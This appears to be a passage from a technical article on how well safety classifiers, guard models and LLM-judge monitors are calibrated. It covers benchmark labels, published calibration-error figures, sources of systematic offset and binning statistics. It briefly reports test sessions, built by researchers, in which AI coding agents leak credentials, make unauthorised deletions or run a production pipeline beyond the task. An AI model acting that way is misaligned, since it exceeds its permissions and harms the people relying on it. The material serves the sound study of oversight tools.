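Another objection is that the more disputed a concept is, the easier it is for a judge to pass the agreement test with labels that hide the dispute. Some concepts have no settled truth, and people who understand a message may still disagree about whether it is harmful. Suppose 60% of people would call a certain kind of message harmful. Two people chosen at random agree about such a message 52% of the time. A judge that always answers "harmful" agrees with a random person 60% of the time, which is more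 often than two people agree with each other. But it labels all of these messages harmful, even though 40% of people would disagree.

For such concepts, it may be better to change the target, so that a predicted risk of 0.6 means that 60% of people would call the message harmful. A developer can test this by collecting several human labels per item. A single label from a judge can't show how people are divided, however representative the judge's opinion is. A developer could instead use the judge to apply a moderation policy, which has to draw a line somewhere. This is reasonable if the developer has written the policy down and checked that the judge follows it. The target is then the policy, and the relevant human labels come from people trained to apply it rather than from whichever annotators are available.

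The size of the check also matters, even when agreement is nearly perfect. In *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two computer science students reviewed 128 labels from a dataset for guard models. One agreed with all of them and the other with all but one. This is good evidence against widespread mislabelling. But if half of the 128 items were harmless, finding no errors among those 64 would still allow a false-positive rate of up to about 4.6%, using a 95% bound. If 1% of messages were harmful, a labeller with that false-positive rate and perfect sensitivity would mark about 5.5% of messages as harmful. The students also seem to have seen the existing labels during their review, which makes agreement easier than labelling from scratch, whereas the auditor in *MIRROR* worked with the automated scores hidden.

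An agreement check can catch a judge that has misunderstood its task. To support a claim about calibration, the check would also have to report false positives and false negatives separately, preferably within each range of the classifier's score.

### What the guard-model tables measure

Guard models have the most extensive published calibration figures of any safety classifiers. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks in 2024. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE for classifying prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for classifying responses, at 11.4%. On prompts containing jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, WildGuard classified well but had an ECE of 34.9%, so a good guard model can still give poorly calibrated probabilities. Most of the models tested are now old.

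Lek and colleagues published a newer comparison in September 2026, with 13 guard models and seven benchmarks. It includes their own LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain a text. LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average ECE, at 0.0875. These are some of the results:

| Guard model | Average ECE over seven benchmarks | ECE on BeaverTails | ECE on PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|
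| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.088 | 0.142 | 0.151 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.095 | 0.266 | 0.075 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.109 | 0.127 | 0.238 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.138 | 0.120 | 0.235 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 0.166 | 0.105 | 0.344 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.198 | 0.424 | 0.064 |

Whether these numbers describe calibration to people or to other models depends on who labelled the benchmarks. Liu and colleagues describe each of their datasets in an appendix. Lek and colleagues use the labels that came with the datasets, without naming the labellers. Together, the two papers give this picture:

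| Benchmark | Liu and colleagues, 2024 | Lek and colleagues, 2026 | What the papers state about the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | yes | yes | Human annotation |
| Aegis Safety Test | yes | no | Human annotation |
| HarmBench Response | yes | no | Human labelling |
| SimpleSafetyTests | yes | no | People wrote every prompt to be harmful |
| HarmBench Prompt | yes | no | Every prompt is meant to elicit harmful output |
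| XSTest | yes | yes | Safe and unsafe prompts; labeller not named |
| OpenAI Moderation | yes | yes | Labeller not named |
| ToxicChat | yes | yes | Labeller not named |
| SafeRLHF | yes | yes | Labeller not named |
| WildGuardMix Test | yes | no | Labeller not named |
| HarmBench-adv | yes | no | Labeller not named |
| XSTest-Response | no | yes | Labeller not named |
| PHTest | no | yes | "Harmless" annotation; labeller not named |

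Neither paper describes any of these benchmarks as model-labelled, so it would be wrong to dismiss the tables as models grading models. But among the seven benchmarks in the 2026 comparison, BeaverTails is the only one whose labels either paper attributes to people. For the other six, finding out who or what assigned the labels requires checking each benchmark's own documentation.

Qwen3Guard 0.6B has the lowest ECE on BeaverTails, although it ranks eleventh of 13 on average, and LLaDA-Guard drops to sixth. One benchmark is weak evidence, and some guard models may have trained on similar data. Still, a developer who wants probabilities that match human labels can't simply choose the model with the best average ECE.

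PHTest distorts the average in another way. Lek and colleagues kept only its harmless prompts, so a model that rarely flags anything does well. ShieldGemma 2B has the lowest ECE of all 13 models on PHTest and the highest on BeaverTails, where it misses most unsafe responses. SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench Prompt contain only unsafe prompts, so a model that flags almost everything does well on them.

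The figures also aren't comparable across papers. Llama Guard 3 has an ECE of 13.9% on XSTest in the 2024 study and 7.7% in the 2026 one, apparently with the same prompts and labels. The difference probably comes from how the researchers prompted the model, extracted its probabilities or grouped them into bins. Both papers compute ECE from the model's confidence in the most likely class, so their tables don't show whether a guard model overestimates or underestimates risk.

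Unfamiliar inputs can produce much larger errors. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on logs of AI agents using tools and on cases where the user supplies the safety policy. Every public guard model they tested had an ECE above 30 percentage points on at least one of three benchmarks. A few mislabelled items are unlikely to explain an error that large, but different definitions of "unsafe" could, so the origin of the labels matters here too.

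ProbGuard's calibration is measured against CalibEval, whose verdicts supply both the training targets and the test targets. On responses from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to one set of prompts, ProbGuard's ECE is 0.025, compared with 0.098 for the best of 13 competing methods. The competitors did not learn from CalibEval, so part of ProbGuard's advantage may come from being trained to match CalibEval's standards. ProbGuard's lowest ECE is 0.007, for responses from Google's Gemma 2. But CalibEval labelled 5.8% of safe responses unsafe in its own evaluation. If its error rate is similar on Gemma 2's responses, the errors could shift the measured risk by several times the reported ECE.

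*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports such labels well. For one of its benchmarks, senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 test directories. The researchers then tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 of the engineers' on average, and used it to score the other 39. They acknowledge that most of this benchmark therefore measures agreement with a model rather than with human judgement, and they decline to call its labels "expert human labels".

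## Where systematic offsets come from

A calibration curve can stay on one side of the diagonal because a strict judge labelled the test set, because the training data differ from the test data, or because the classifier's scores shift on unfamiliar text. Some of these causes don't involve the judge, and some produce almost identical curves.

### Strict and lenient judges

Two judges can rank texts in nearly the same order while one gives consistently higher scores. If a score of 8 or more counts as positive, a judge that scores every text one point higher turns the 7s into positives, but a text that scored 2 stays negative. A judge's strictness therefore mostly changes the labels of borderline texts, the ones a good classifier gives intermediate risks.

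The effect is easiest to describe with odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. As a simple model, assume that switching to the stricter judge multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same factor $k$ at every predicted risk $s$. If the classifier was calibrated to the milder judge, its curve against the stricter one is

$$q(s) = \frac{k\,s}{1 - s + k\,s}.$$

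With $k = 2$, predicted risks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to observed shares of 0.18, 0.67 and 0.95. The curve bows upward and the gap is largest near the middle, whereas a judge with fixed error rates produces a straight line with the largest gap at one end.

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) shows how much judges can differ. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, inserted failures such as leaked credentials and unauthorised deletions into recorded sessions of AI coding agents. It then had 16 language models score the severity of 2,904 sessions from 1 to 10, using the same written criteria. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give high scores, and Claude models low ones. Apollo describes two sessions in detail:

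| Scorer | Agent runs a full production pipeline when asked only to fix a bug and write tests | Agent commits a website token that is public by design |
|---|---|---|
| Reference score | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

With a threshold of 7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the two GPT models would label the first session positive, and only GPT-5.5 would label the second positive. Gemini 2.5 Pro is among the strictest judges of the first session and the most lenient of the second, so a single factor $k$ only roughly describes a judge. Apollo notes that a model can score minor failures too high and serious ones too low. Asking the same model several times barely helped in most cases, because averaging removes random variation but not a consistent tendency.

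Apollo's reference scores also come from language models, which followed a longer procedure and had access to the details of each inserted failure. The researchers refined the procedure until it matched their judgement in 99 of 100 cases, but they warn that it may still be biased. The test is good evidence that judges differ from one another, but weaker evidence about which ones match people.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared human marks with those of 12 judges on the same 977 essays from ENEM, a Brazilian school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The judges' average deviations from the human marks spanned 219 points, yet every judge's correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding 100 points to every mark doesn't change a correlation, so a developer who picks a judge by its correlation with human marks can't tell how strict it is. On a different collection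 of essays, the average marks of two trained human raters differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

I can find no general rule about whether language models are stricter than people.

 

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models graded essays more harshly than people did. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), by contrast, found that four of five judges were more lenient than human experts when grading answers about Arabic culture and language. The fifth, GPT-5.4, differed from the experts by only about one percentage point on average. GPT-5.4 was also stricter than most other judges in Apollo's test, but no stricter on average than the reference. A judge that is stricter than other models may therefore be close to the human standard.

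A judge's strictness can matter even on narrow yes-or-no questions. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026), two judges checked whether intentionally wrong medical answers were still wrong after being rewritten. With the same criteria and cutoff, GPT-5 Nano rejected 120 of 300 rewrites and Grok 4.3 rejected one.

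A strict judge produces an offset only if it labels either the training or the test data and a different judge, or a person, labels the other. If it labels both, the classifier learns to be equally strict and the calibration curve doesn't show the strictness. Developers sometimes have to change judges. Mishra and colleagues used Grok 4.1 Fast in an earlier round but switched to Grok 4.3 because the older model was no longer supported.

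### Wrong labels in the training data

If random errors flip a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training labels, a classifier that fits them perfectly gives an item with true probability $m$ a predicted risk of

$$s = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,m.$$

When 10% of the training labels are flipped, the classifier gives a risk of 0.1 to items that are certainly negative and 0.9 to items that are certainly positive. Against correct test labels, its calibration curve is too steep, falling below the diagonal at low risks and above it at high ones. The classifier is underconfident, but its average risk on a balanced test set is still correct.

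One-sided judge errors produce an offset. If the judge misses 20% of harmful messages and never flags a harmless one, the predicted risk is $0.8m$, and the curve against correct labels is above the diagonal everywhere. If it instead flags 20% of harmless messages and misses no harmful ones, the predicted risk is $0.2 + 0.8m$ and the curve is below the diagonal. The same judge-error formula applies when the mistakes are in the test labels instead of the predicted risks, but the curve is then on the opposite side of the diagonal.

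Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested the effect of wrong labels by adding them on purpose. Their classifier, Laya, takes a message and a question with fixed options, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and gives each option a probability. A Qwen language model generated 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test examples. Khan and Misri replaced some of the training labels but none of the test labels. The new label was a random wrong option under symmetric noise, and under confusable-pair noise it was the wrong option that models trained on the original labels ranked as most likely.

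| Training labels replaced | Accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy, in points | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | +6.6 | 7.0% |
| 10%, symmetric | 86.7% | −4.6 | 6.4% |
| 20%, symmetric | 83.5% | −12.3 | 13.1% |
| 40%, symmetric | 78.1% | −24.3 | 24.4% |
| 20%, confusable pairs | 79.4% | −7.2 | 8.9% |

Laya's average confidence, meaning the probability of the option it chose, was 93.5% with the original labels and 82%, 71% and 54% at the three levels of symmetric noise. Multiplying 93.5% by the share of labels left intact gives 84%, 75% and 56%, so confidence fell roughly in proportion to that share. Accuracy fell more slowly because the correct option was usually still the most common label for similar messages.

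At 10% noise, Laya went from overconfident to underconfident, as the gap between its confidence and accuracy moved from +6.6 to −4.6 points. ECE barely changed because it doesn't measure the sign of the gap. A developer who tracked only ECE would think calibration had improved slightly.

Two things could have lowered the model's confidence: the wrong labels in the training loss, and the temperature, which scales the model's raw outputs before they become probabilities. Laya's trainer fits temperatures on a tenth of the training examples, and in these runs some of those examples had wrong labels too. No run separates the two effects. Refitting the temperatures on correct labels would show how much of the underconfidence comes from that step, and would take much less compute than repeating the training.

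Khan and Misri ran each noisy condition only once. ECE ranged from 6.6% to 7.3% over the four runs with the original labels, so chance probably doesn't explain a change of 11 points or more, but the exact figures could easily differ in another run. Language models wrote and screened all the labels, and the test examples came from the same generator as the training examples. Khan and Misri say that their results aren't evidence about human labels.

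A real judge's errors probably aren't symmetric either. A model from another family disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. On questions with several named options, 16 of its 33 disagreements (48%) matched the confusable pair, compared with about 27% expected by chance. Confusable-pair noise reduced accuracy more than symmetric noise at the same rate, but left a smaller confidence gap. The wrong labels from confusable-pair noise are consistent, so a model can learn them as if they were correct.

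Training for many passes on a small dataset can also worsen calibration. When Khan and Misri trained on 143 examples for 54 passes instead of 4, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 76.2%, but ECE rose from 6.7% to 20.6%. The likely reason is overconfidence, since Laya was already overconfident on clean data.

### Leaving out ambiguous texts

To see what discarding the judge's middle scores does to a test set, take 100 messages at each of three predicted risks, and count a judge score of 6 or more as positive:

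| Predicted risk | Scores 1–3 | Scores 4–5 | Scores 6–7 | Scores 8–10 | Positive among all messages | Positive after removing scores 4–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 20% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 60 | 80% | 92% |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated on all the messages. After the middle scores are gone, its curve is too steep, and it looks underconfident.

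Filtering out texts with intermediate scores creates an offset when most of those texts belong to one class. If only scores of 8 or more count as positive, every discarded text is negative, and removing them raises the calibration curve at every predicted risk. For example, a group of 100 messages might have 50 high scores, 10 low scores and 40 in between. A predicted risk of 0.5 is correct for the whole group, but 50 of the 60 messages left after filtering, or 83%, are positive.

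Filtering the training data in the same way removes this problem from the test but not from live use. The classifier in the table would learn risks of 0.08, 0.50 and 0.92 for the three groups, which match the filtered test set exactly. On live traffic, where the ambiguous messages remain, the true shares are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80, so the classifier is overconfident and its curve is flatter than the diagonal. A real classifier could do worse because its training data contained no ambiguous messages.

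McKenzie and colleagues discarded middle scores from both their training and test data, so this step alone is unlikely to explain their probes' offset. Khan and Misri also filtered their examples, keeping each one only if the Qwen model chose the intended answer when it reread the example without the label. This filter removes unclear examples but keeps any mistake the model makes both times.

Filtering by the judge's stated confidence can also bias the remaining data. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had GPT-5-nano rate whether about 4,000 sentences from US Federal Reserve minutes favoured tighter or looser monetary policy. They then estimated how strongly the average stance was related to changes in consumer prices. The coefficient was 0.086 with human labels, 0.048 with all of GPT-5-nano's ratings, and 0.026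 with only the ratings it gave more than 90% confidence, so filtering moved the estimate further from the human one. This is one case based on 37 documents, but it shows why a developer should check a confidence filter before assuming it leaves cleaner data.

### Hard labels and soft labels

Instead of discarding uncertain texts, a developer can keep the judge's uncertainty in the training data. A hard label is 0 or 1, while a soft label is a probability $q$. The usual training loss for a soft label is

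$$-q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest when the predicted risk $p$ equals $q$.

If a judge assigns a 60% probability of harm to each of 100 similar messages, rounding those probabilities gives all 100 a label of 1, and the classifier learns a risk close to 1. With soft labels, it learns 0.6, which is correct if the judge's probabilities are well calibrated, because about 60 of the messages are then harmful. Hard labels can produce the same result if the judge's verdicts vary, so that about 60 of the 100 messages get a 1. Soft labels therefore help most when the judge gives the same verdict on all similar borderline cases.

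Soft labels also pass on any error in the judge's confidence. Wang and colleagues asked eight language models to score texts for qualities such as politeness and hatefulness, and to state how likely each score was to be close to the human one. Averaged over 14 such qualities, the models' calibration errors were between 0.34 and 0.54.

The researchers still got better probabilities by training BERT, a small language model, on soft labels from GPT-5-nano. They divided the scale into 10 or 11 categories, assigned GPT-5-nano's stated confidence to the category it chose, and spread the remaining probability evenly over the others. With 10 categories and 70% confidence, the chosen category gets 0.70 and each of the others about 0.03. Over nine datasets, BERT's average ECE was 0.228, compared with 0.403 for GPT-5-nano's stated confidence. On hate speech, the most relevant dataset for safety, ECE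 fell from 0.659 to 0.468, which is still very poor.

These results don't show that soft labels are better than hard ones, because Wang and colleagues didn't train a BERT model on hard labels for comparison. If GPT-5-nano puts similar sentences in different categories, a model trained on hard labels would also learn to spread its probability over those categories. Some of the improvement may come from this averaging.

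### A different share of positives

Developers often train on equal numbers of positive and negative texts, although positives may be rare in live traffic. For a text $x$, Bayes' rule gives the odds that it is positive as

$$\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid +)}{P(x\mid -)} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi},$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate. The first factor on the right measures how much more typical the text is of positives than of negatives, and it doesn't depend on the base rate. If the base rate changes from $\pi$ in training to $\pi'$ in use, a predicted risk $p$ should therefore become $p'$, with

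$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

A score of 0.9 has odds of 9. If the classifier was trained on balanced data and the live base rate is 1%, multiplying the odds by 1/99 corrects for the difference, giving odds of 0.091 and a risk of about 8%.

| Score learned at a 50% base rate | Risk at 10% | Risk at 1% | Risk at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
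| 0.9 | 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

Without the correction, the live calibration curve lies far below the diagonal. This offset does not appear on a balanced test set, because that set has the same base rate as the training data. If the test set has a larger share of positives than the training set, the curve lies above the diagonal.

The correction needs a good estimate of the live base rate, and a judge may not provide one. The judge from the rare-positives example labels 5.85% of messages harmful when only 1% are. Using 5.85% in the correction turns a score of 0.9 into a risk of 36% instead of 8%.

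The formula also assumes that each class contains the same kinds of text in training and in use. If live traffic contains many ambiguous negatives that the developer left out of the training data, a score of 0.9 could correspond to a probability below 8%. If most live messages are more obviously harmless than the training negatives, the probability could be above 8%.

### A different kind of text

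Classifiers trained on synthetic text often have to classify messages from real people, whose style may differ. If the change in style shifts every text's activations by about the same amount, it also shifts all of an activation probe's raw scores by about the same amount.

If each raw score falls by 1, predicted risks of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 become 0.77, 0.27 and 0.04. AUROC doesn't change, but if the classifier was calibrated before the shift, half of the texts that now get a predicted risk of 0.27 are positive, and the calibration curve rises above the diagonal. In the odds formula for a strict judge, this shift corresponds to $k = e$, or about 2.7. A new style can also stretch the scores, which makes the classifier overconfident, or compress them, which makes it underconfident.

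Mishra and colleagues measured the effect of style on probes that predict whether an answer to a medical question is correct. They took 500 exam questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite every pair in four styles. They trained probes for four language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 400 questions in textbook style, and used the other 100 for testing. The labels come from the exam's answer key, so a judge's opinion of what is correct plays no part in them. These are the average ECEs, before and after two kinds of recalibration:

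| Style | Raw | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient's question | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Average | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

Isotonic regression fits a rising staircase instead of Platt scaling's smooth curve, and the researchers suspect that it overfitted the small sample.

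More than half of the raw error was already present on texts in the training style. The probes had thousands of weights and only 800 training texts, so overfitting is a plausible cause. The new styles added another 0.13 to 0.17. The recalibration results are harder to interpret because it is unclear from the paper whether each style had its own correction or all shared one fitted to textbook-style answers.

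The published accuracy and F1 figures indicate the direction of the errors, because we can use them to work out how many answers scored above 0.5. Half of the answers in every style are correct, so a calibrated probe should give an average score of 0.5. The Llama-3-8B probe scored 50% of answers above 0.5 in textbook style, 37% for patients' questions, 75% for clinical notes and 32% in colloquial style. The Gemma-3-4B probe scored only 8% of clinical notes above 0.5. Clinical notes therefore seem to push one model's scores up and the other's down. Some of the difference may come from the choice of layer, since the researchers selected the best layer separately for each model and style.

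Ranking declined less, with AUROC falling by about 0.10 on average between the textbook style and the others. On 84 questions that real patients had posted on Reddit, ranking remained fairly good for two of the four models, with an AUROC of 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.68 for Llama-3-8B. Mishra and colleagues report no ECE for those questions. All their calibration results are for text that Claude rewrote, so they show that style alone can disturb calibration but not how large the error is on human writing.

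### Telling the causes apart

A stricter test judge, a higher base rate in the test set and a uniform drop in raw scores can all multiply the odds by a constant, and so produce the same upward bow. A developer can't distinguish them by the shape of the curve, and has to change one part of the pipeline at a time to see whether the curve moves.

| Cause | Effect on the calibration curve | Check |
|---|---|---|
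| The test judge is stricter than the training judge | Above the diagonal, mostly in the middle; below it if the test judge is more lenient | Have both judges label the same texts and compare their shares of positives |
| Random errors in the training labels | Too steep against correct labels | Compare mean confidence with accuracy and keep the sign |
| The training judge misses positives | Above the diagonal against correct labels; below it if the judge flags too many negatives | Count misses and false alarms separately in a human-labelled sample of the training data |
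| Ambiguous texts removed from the test set only | Too steep; also above the diagonal if most of the removed texts are negative | Put the texts back, label them and redraw the curve |
| Ambiguous texts removed from both training and test sets | On the diagonal in the test, too flat in live use | Test on an unfiltered sample of live traffic |
| Uncertain verdicts rounded to hard labels | Too flat against human labels | Train a second classifier on soft labels and compare the two on human labels |
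| Too many training passes over too few examples | Too flat | Compare the curves for training texts and unseen texts of the same kind |
| Positives rarer in live use than in training | Below the diagonal in live use | Estimate the live base rate from a random human-labelled sample and apply the odds correction |
| A new kind of text | Above or below the diagonal, or a change in steepness | Draw one curve for unseen texts in the training style and one for each new kind |

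## How bins and sample counts distort a calibration curve

Before looking for the cause of an offset, we need to know whether it is real. A calibration curve is an estimate from a limited number of items, and its shape depends on how those items are binned. Wide bins can hide errors, and bins with few items can show errors that don't exist.

### Wide bins hide errors

Nixon and colleagues give an extreme example. A test set contains 450 positive items, all with a predicted risk of 0.48, and 550 negative items, all with 0.42. With ten equal-width bins, all 1,000 items fall in the bin from 0.4 to 0.5. Their mean predicted risk is 0.447 and the share of positives is 0.45, so ECE is 0.003. But the predicted risk is 0.52 too low for every positive item and 0.42 too high for every negative one, an average absolute error of 0.465.

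Few real classifiers go from 0% to 100% positive over such a narrow range of scores. Errors cancel within a bin only if the classifier underestimates risk at some of the bin's scores and overestimates it at others. If the curve crosses the diagonal once, this can happen in at most one bin. The line $0.05 + 0.85s$ from the section on judge errors crosses once. With unlimited data and evenly spread scores, its ECE is 0.025 with one bin, 0.038 with two, and 0.042 with three, which equals the true error.

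With unlimited data, binning can therefore hide calibration error but can't add to it. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, show that $B$ equal-width bins hide at most $(1+L)/B$ if the true share of positives changes by at most $L$ times as much as the score. Binning hides the least error when the scores are offset, because most of the gaps between score and true share then have the same sign and few of them cancel.

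### Bins with few items create errors

Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated and a bin contains $m$ items, all with predicted risk $p$. Each item is positive with probability $p$, so the observed share of positives varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$. Unless $m$ is very small, the share roughly follows a normal distribution, and a normal variable is on average $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean. The expected absolute gap is therefore

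$$E\left|\bar{y}-p\right| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{\pi m}}.$$

Because ECE ignores the signs of the gaps, chance gaps above and below the diagonal add up instead of cancelling. The expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated classifier is the average over the bins of $0.8\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of items in each bin. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and ten equal-count bins, the average of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is close to 0.40. MTS Dialog, the test set in the worked case, has 86 items, or 8.6 per bin, so the expected ECE is 0.8 × 0.40 / √8.6, or about 0.11. For the largest test set in that study, which has 2,984 items, it is about 0.02.

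| Test items | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 0.077 | 0.108 | 0.151 |
| 540 | 0.031 | 0.043 | 0.060 |
| 2,984 | 0.013 | 0.018 | 0.026 |

All these values belong to a classifier with a true calibration error of zero, and they vary from one test set to the next. With 86 items and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated classifier would usually have an ECE between 0.06 and 0.16. Quadrupling the number of items halves the expected ECE, but only if the number of bins stays the same. Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) prove in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* that if the bins keep getting narrower while the number of items in each stays bounded, the expected ECE never falls to zero, however large the test set. They call this a "noise floor". Their ECE weights each bin by its width instead of its number of items, but the same thing happens with the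 usual weights.

Chance inflates ECE most when calibration is good. In a bin with a predicted risk of 0.5 and 8.6 items, the expected absolute gap between predicted risk and observed share is 0.14 if the classifier is calibrated. If the true share is 0.6, a real error of 0.10, the expected gap rises only to 0.16. With 298 items in the bin, the expected gaps are 0.02 and 0.10.

A single point on a curve drawn from a small sample is just as unreliable. If its bin holds 8 or 9 items and the predicted risk is 0.5, the point's standard error is about 0.17, so it could be 0.3 above or below its true position.

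### One dataset, many curves

For the ten messages from the first section, the choice of bins changes both the ECE and the curve. The ECE is 0.14 with any number of equal-width bins from one to six, including the three used there, because every bin's gap is positive. It rises to 0.20 with seven bins and 0.24 with eight, falls to 0.16 with ten, and reaches 0.35 if every message has its own bin. The curve climbs steadily with three bins, but with eight it runs through (0.08, 0.33), (0.16, 0), (0.34, 0) and (0.42, 0.67) before reaching 1.

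Splitting a bin never lowers ECE and can raise it. A developer who wants a low ECE can therefore choose a few wide bins. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues warn that analysts can fudge their results this way, on purpose or by accident. Lane considers metrics without such choices better suited to checking compliance with regulations.

The problem also occurs with real forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues studied daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, from July to September 2016. They plotted the curve of one statistical forecast with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins and got three drastically different results. The ten-bin curve had a sharp spike near 0.25. The other forecasts they plotted for that season had 86 values each, the same as the number of items in MTS Dialog.

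### Equal widths or equal counts

Equal-width bins are easy to read, but they work badly when most scores are close together. Suppose a monitor scores 1,000 messages and predicts a risk below 0.1 for 900 of them and between 0.5 and 0.6 for only 6. The point for those 6 messages has a standard error of about 0.2, yet it looks as important on the plot as the point for the 900. Its weight in the ECE is only 0.006, so the ECE mostly describes the low-scoring messages, which the monitor would never flag.

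Equal-count bins contain 100 messages each, so every point on the curve is about equally reliable. But nine of the ten bins lie below 0.1, and the last one covers everything from 0.1 to 1. An overestimate at 0.9 and an underestimate at 0.3 can cancel inside that bin. Nixon and colleagues, who recommend equal-count bins, acknowledge that the bins can become too wide where scores are sparse. They add that the difference between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 can matter far more than the difference between 0.300 and 0.301, although ECE treats small gaps the same wherever they occur.

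Equal-count bins usually give a better single summary number than equal-width bins. Nixon and colleagues ranked recalibration methods using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins and checked how well the rankings agreed. The mean rank correlation was 0.59 with equal-count bins and 0.37 with equal-width bins. For a monitor, it makes sense to also plot the scores near the flagging threshold separately, with the number of items next to each point.

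### How many bins to use

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias of ECE on artificial test sets whose true error they knew. They generated these sets from smooth curves fitted to the confidence scores and accuracy of ten image classifiers. They used the root mean square of the gaps instead of the average, which gives larger numbers. For the perfect classifier with 86 items and ten bins, the measured error would be about 0.14 instead of 0.11.

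With 200 items, a calibration error estimated at 12% with equal-width bins could correspond to a true error of either 5% or 8%, depending on how the scores were distributed. With 5,000 items, the estimate for a perfectly calibrated model could be off by 2 percentage points. Equal-count bins had less bias than equal-width bins for every binned method and dataset. The number of bins that gave the lowest bias grew with the sample size.

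Futami and Fujisawa derive the rate of growth. Their limit on the error from wide bins shrinks as $1/B$, while their limit on the error from chance grows as $\sqrt{B/N}$, where $N$ is the number of items. For equal-width bins, the sum is

$$\frac{1+L}{B} + \sqrt{\frac{2B\ln 2}{N}},$$

and it is smallest when $B$ grows as the cube root of $N$. Eight times as many items therefore justify only twice as many bins. Going from 86 items to 2,984, a factor of about 35, justifies roughly three times as many.

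The cube root describes how the best number of bins grows with $N$, but it doesn't reliably give the exact number to use, because the formula comes from worst-case limits. With $L = 1$ and 86 items, the sum is smallest at ten bins, but it is still 0.60, far too large to be a useful error bar. A perfectly calibrated model would do best with far fewer bins. In one of Roelofs and colleagues' simulations, the best number for such a model was four or fewer. Futami and Fujisawa also show that, even with the best number of bins, the guaranteed limit on the error shrinks only as the cube root of $N$, so halving it takes eight times as many items.

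Roelofs and colleagues propose using the data to set the number of bins. Their method starts with two equal-count bins and adds more as long as the share of correct predictions never falls from one bin to the next. Chance fluctuations eventually break this order, and the method keeps the last number of bins that preserved it. In a test on the ten image classifiers, the researchers used the new and standard estimates of calibration error to pick one of three recalibration methods. They picked the best method for seven classifiers with the new estimate and for three with the standard one. For perfectly calibrated models, though, the new method tends to use too many bins, and another method that estimates and subtracts the contribution of chance did better.

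### Curves without fixed bins

Isotonic regression, used earlier to recalibrate scores, can also draw the calibration curve. It assumes only that the share of positives never falls as the score rises. The version that Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend sorts the items by score and puts each in its own bin. It then merges neighboring bins whenever the higher-scoring one has a lower share of positives, until no such pair is left.

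In order of score, the ten messages have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. The third is positive and the next two are negative, so these three merge into a bin where the share of positives is 1/3. The sixth and seventh merge into a bin where it is 1/2. The final curve has four levels, 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, and this number follows from the labels rather than from anyone's choice. The curve is reproducible and avoids spikes like the one in the rain data, but it still follows the noise in the labels. With ten messages, the jump from 1/2 to 1 depends on one or two labels.

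Smoothed curves replace bins with a moving average in which nearby items count most. Someone still has to choose how far "nearby" extends, and that choice has the same drawbacks as choosing a bin width. Roelofs and colleagues tested one smoothed estimator, which had the lowest bias of all for perfectly calibrated models but by far the highest for realistic ones. A newer method, Smooth-ECE, sets the distance automatically.

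Cumulative statistics avoid the choice altogether. Sort the $N$ items by score, write $y_j$ for the label of item $j$ (1 or 0) and $s_j$ for its predicted risk, and add up the differences:

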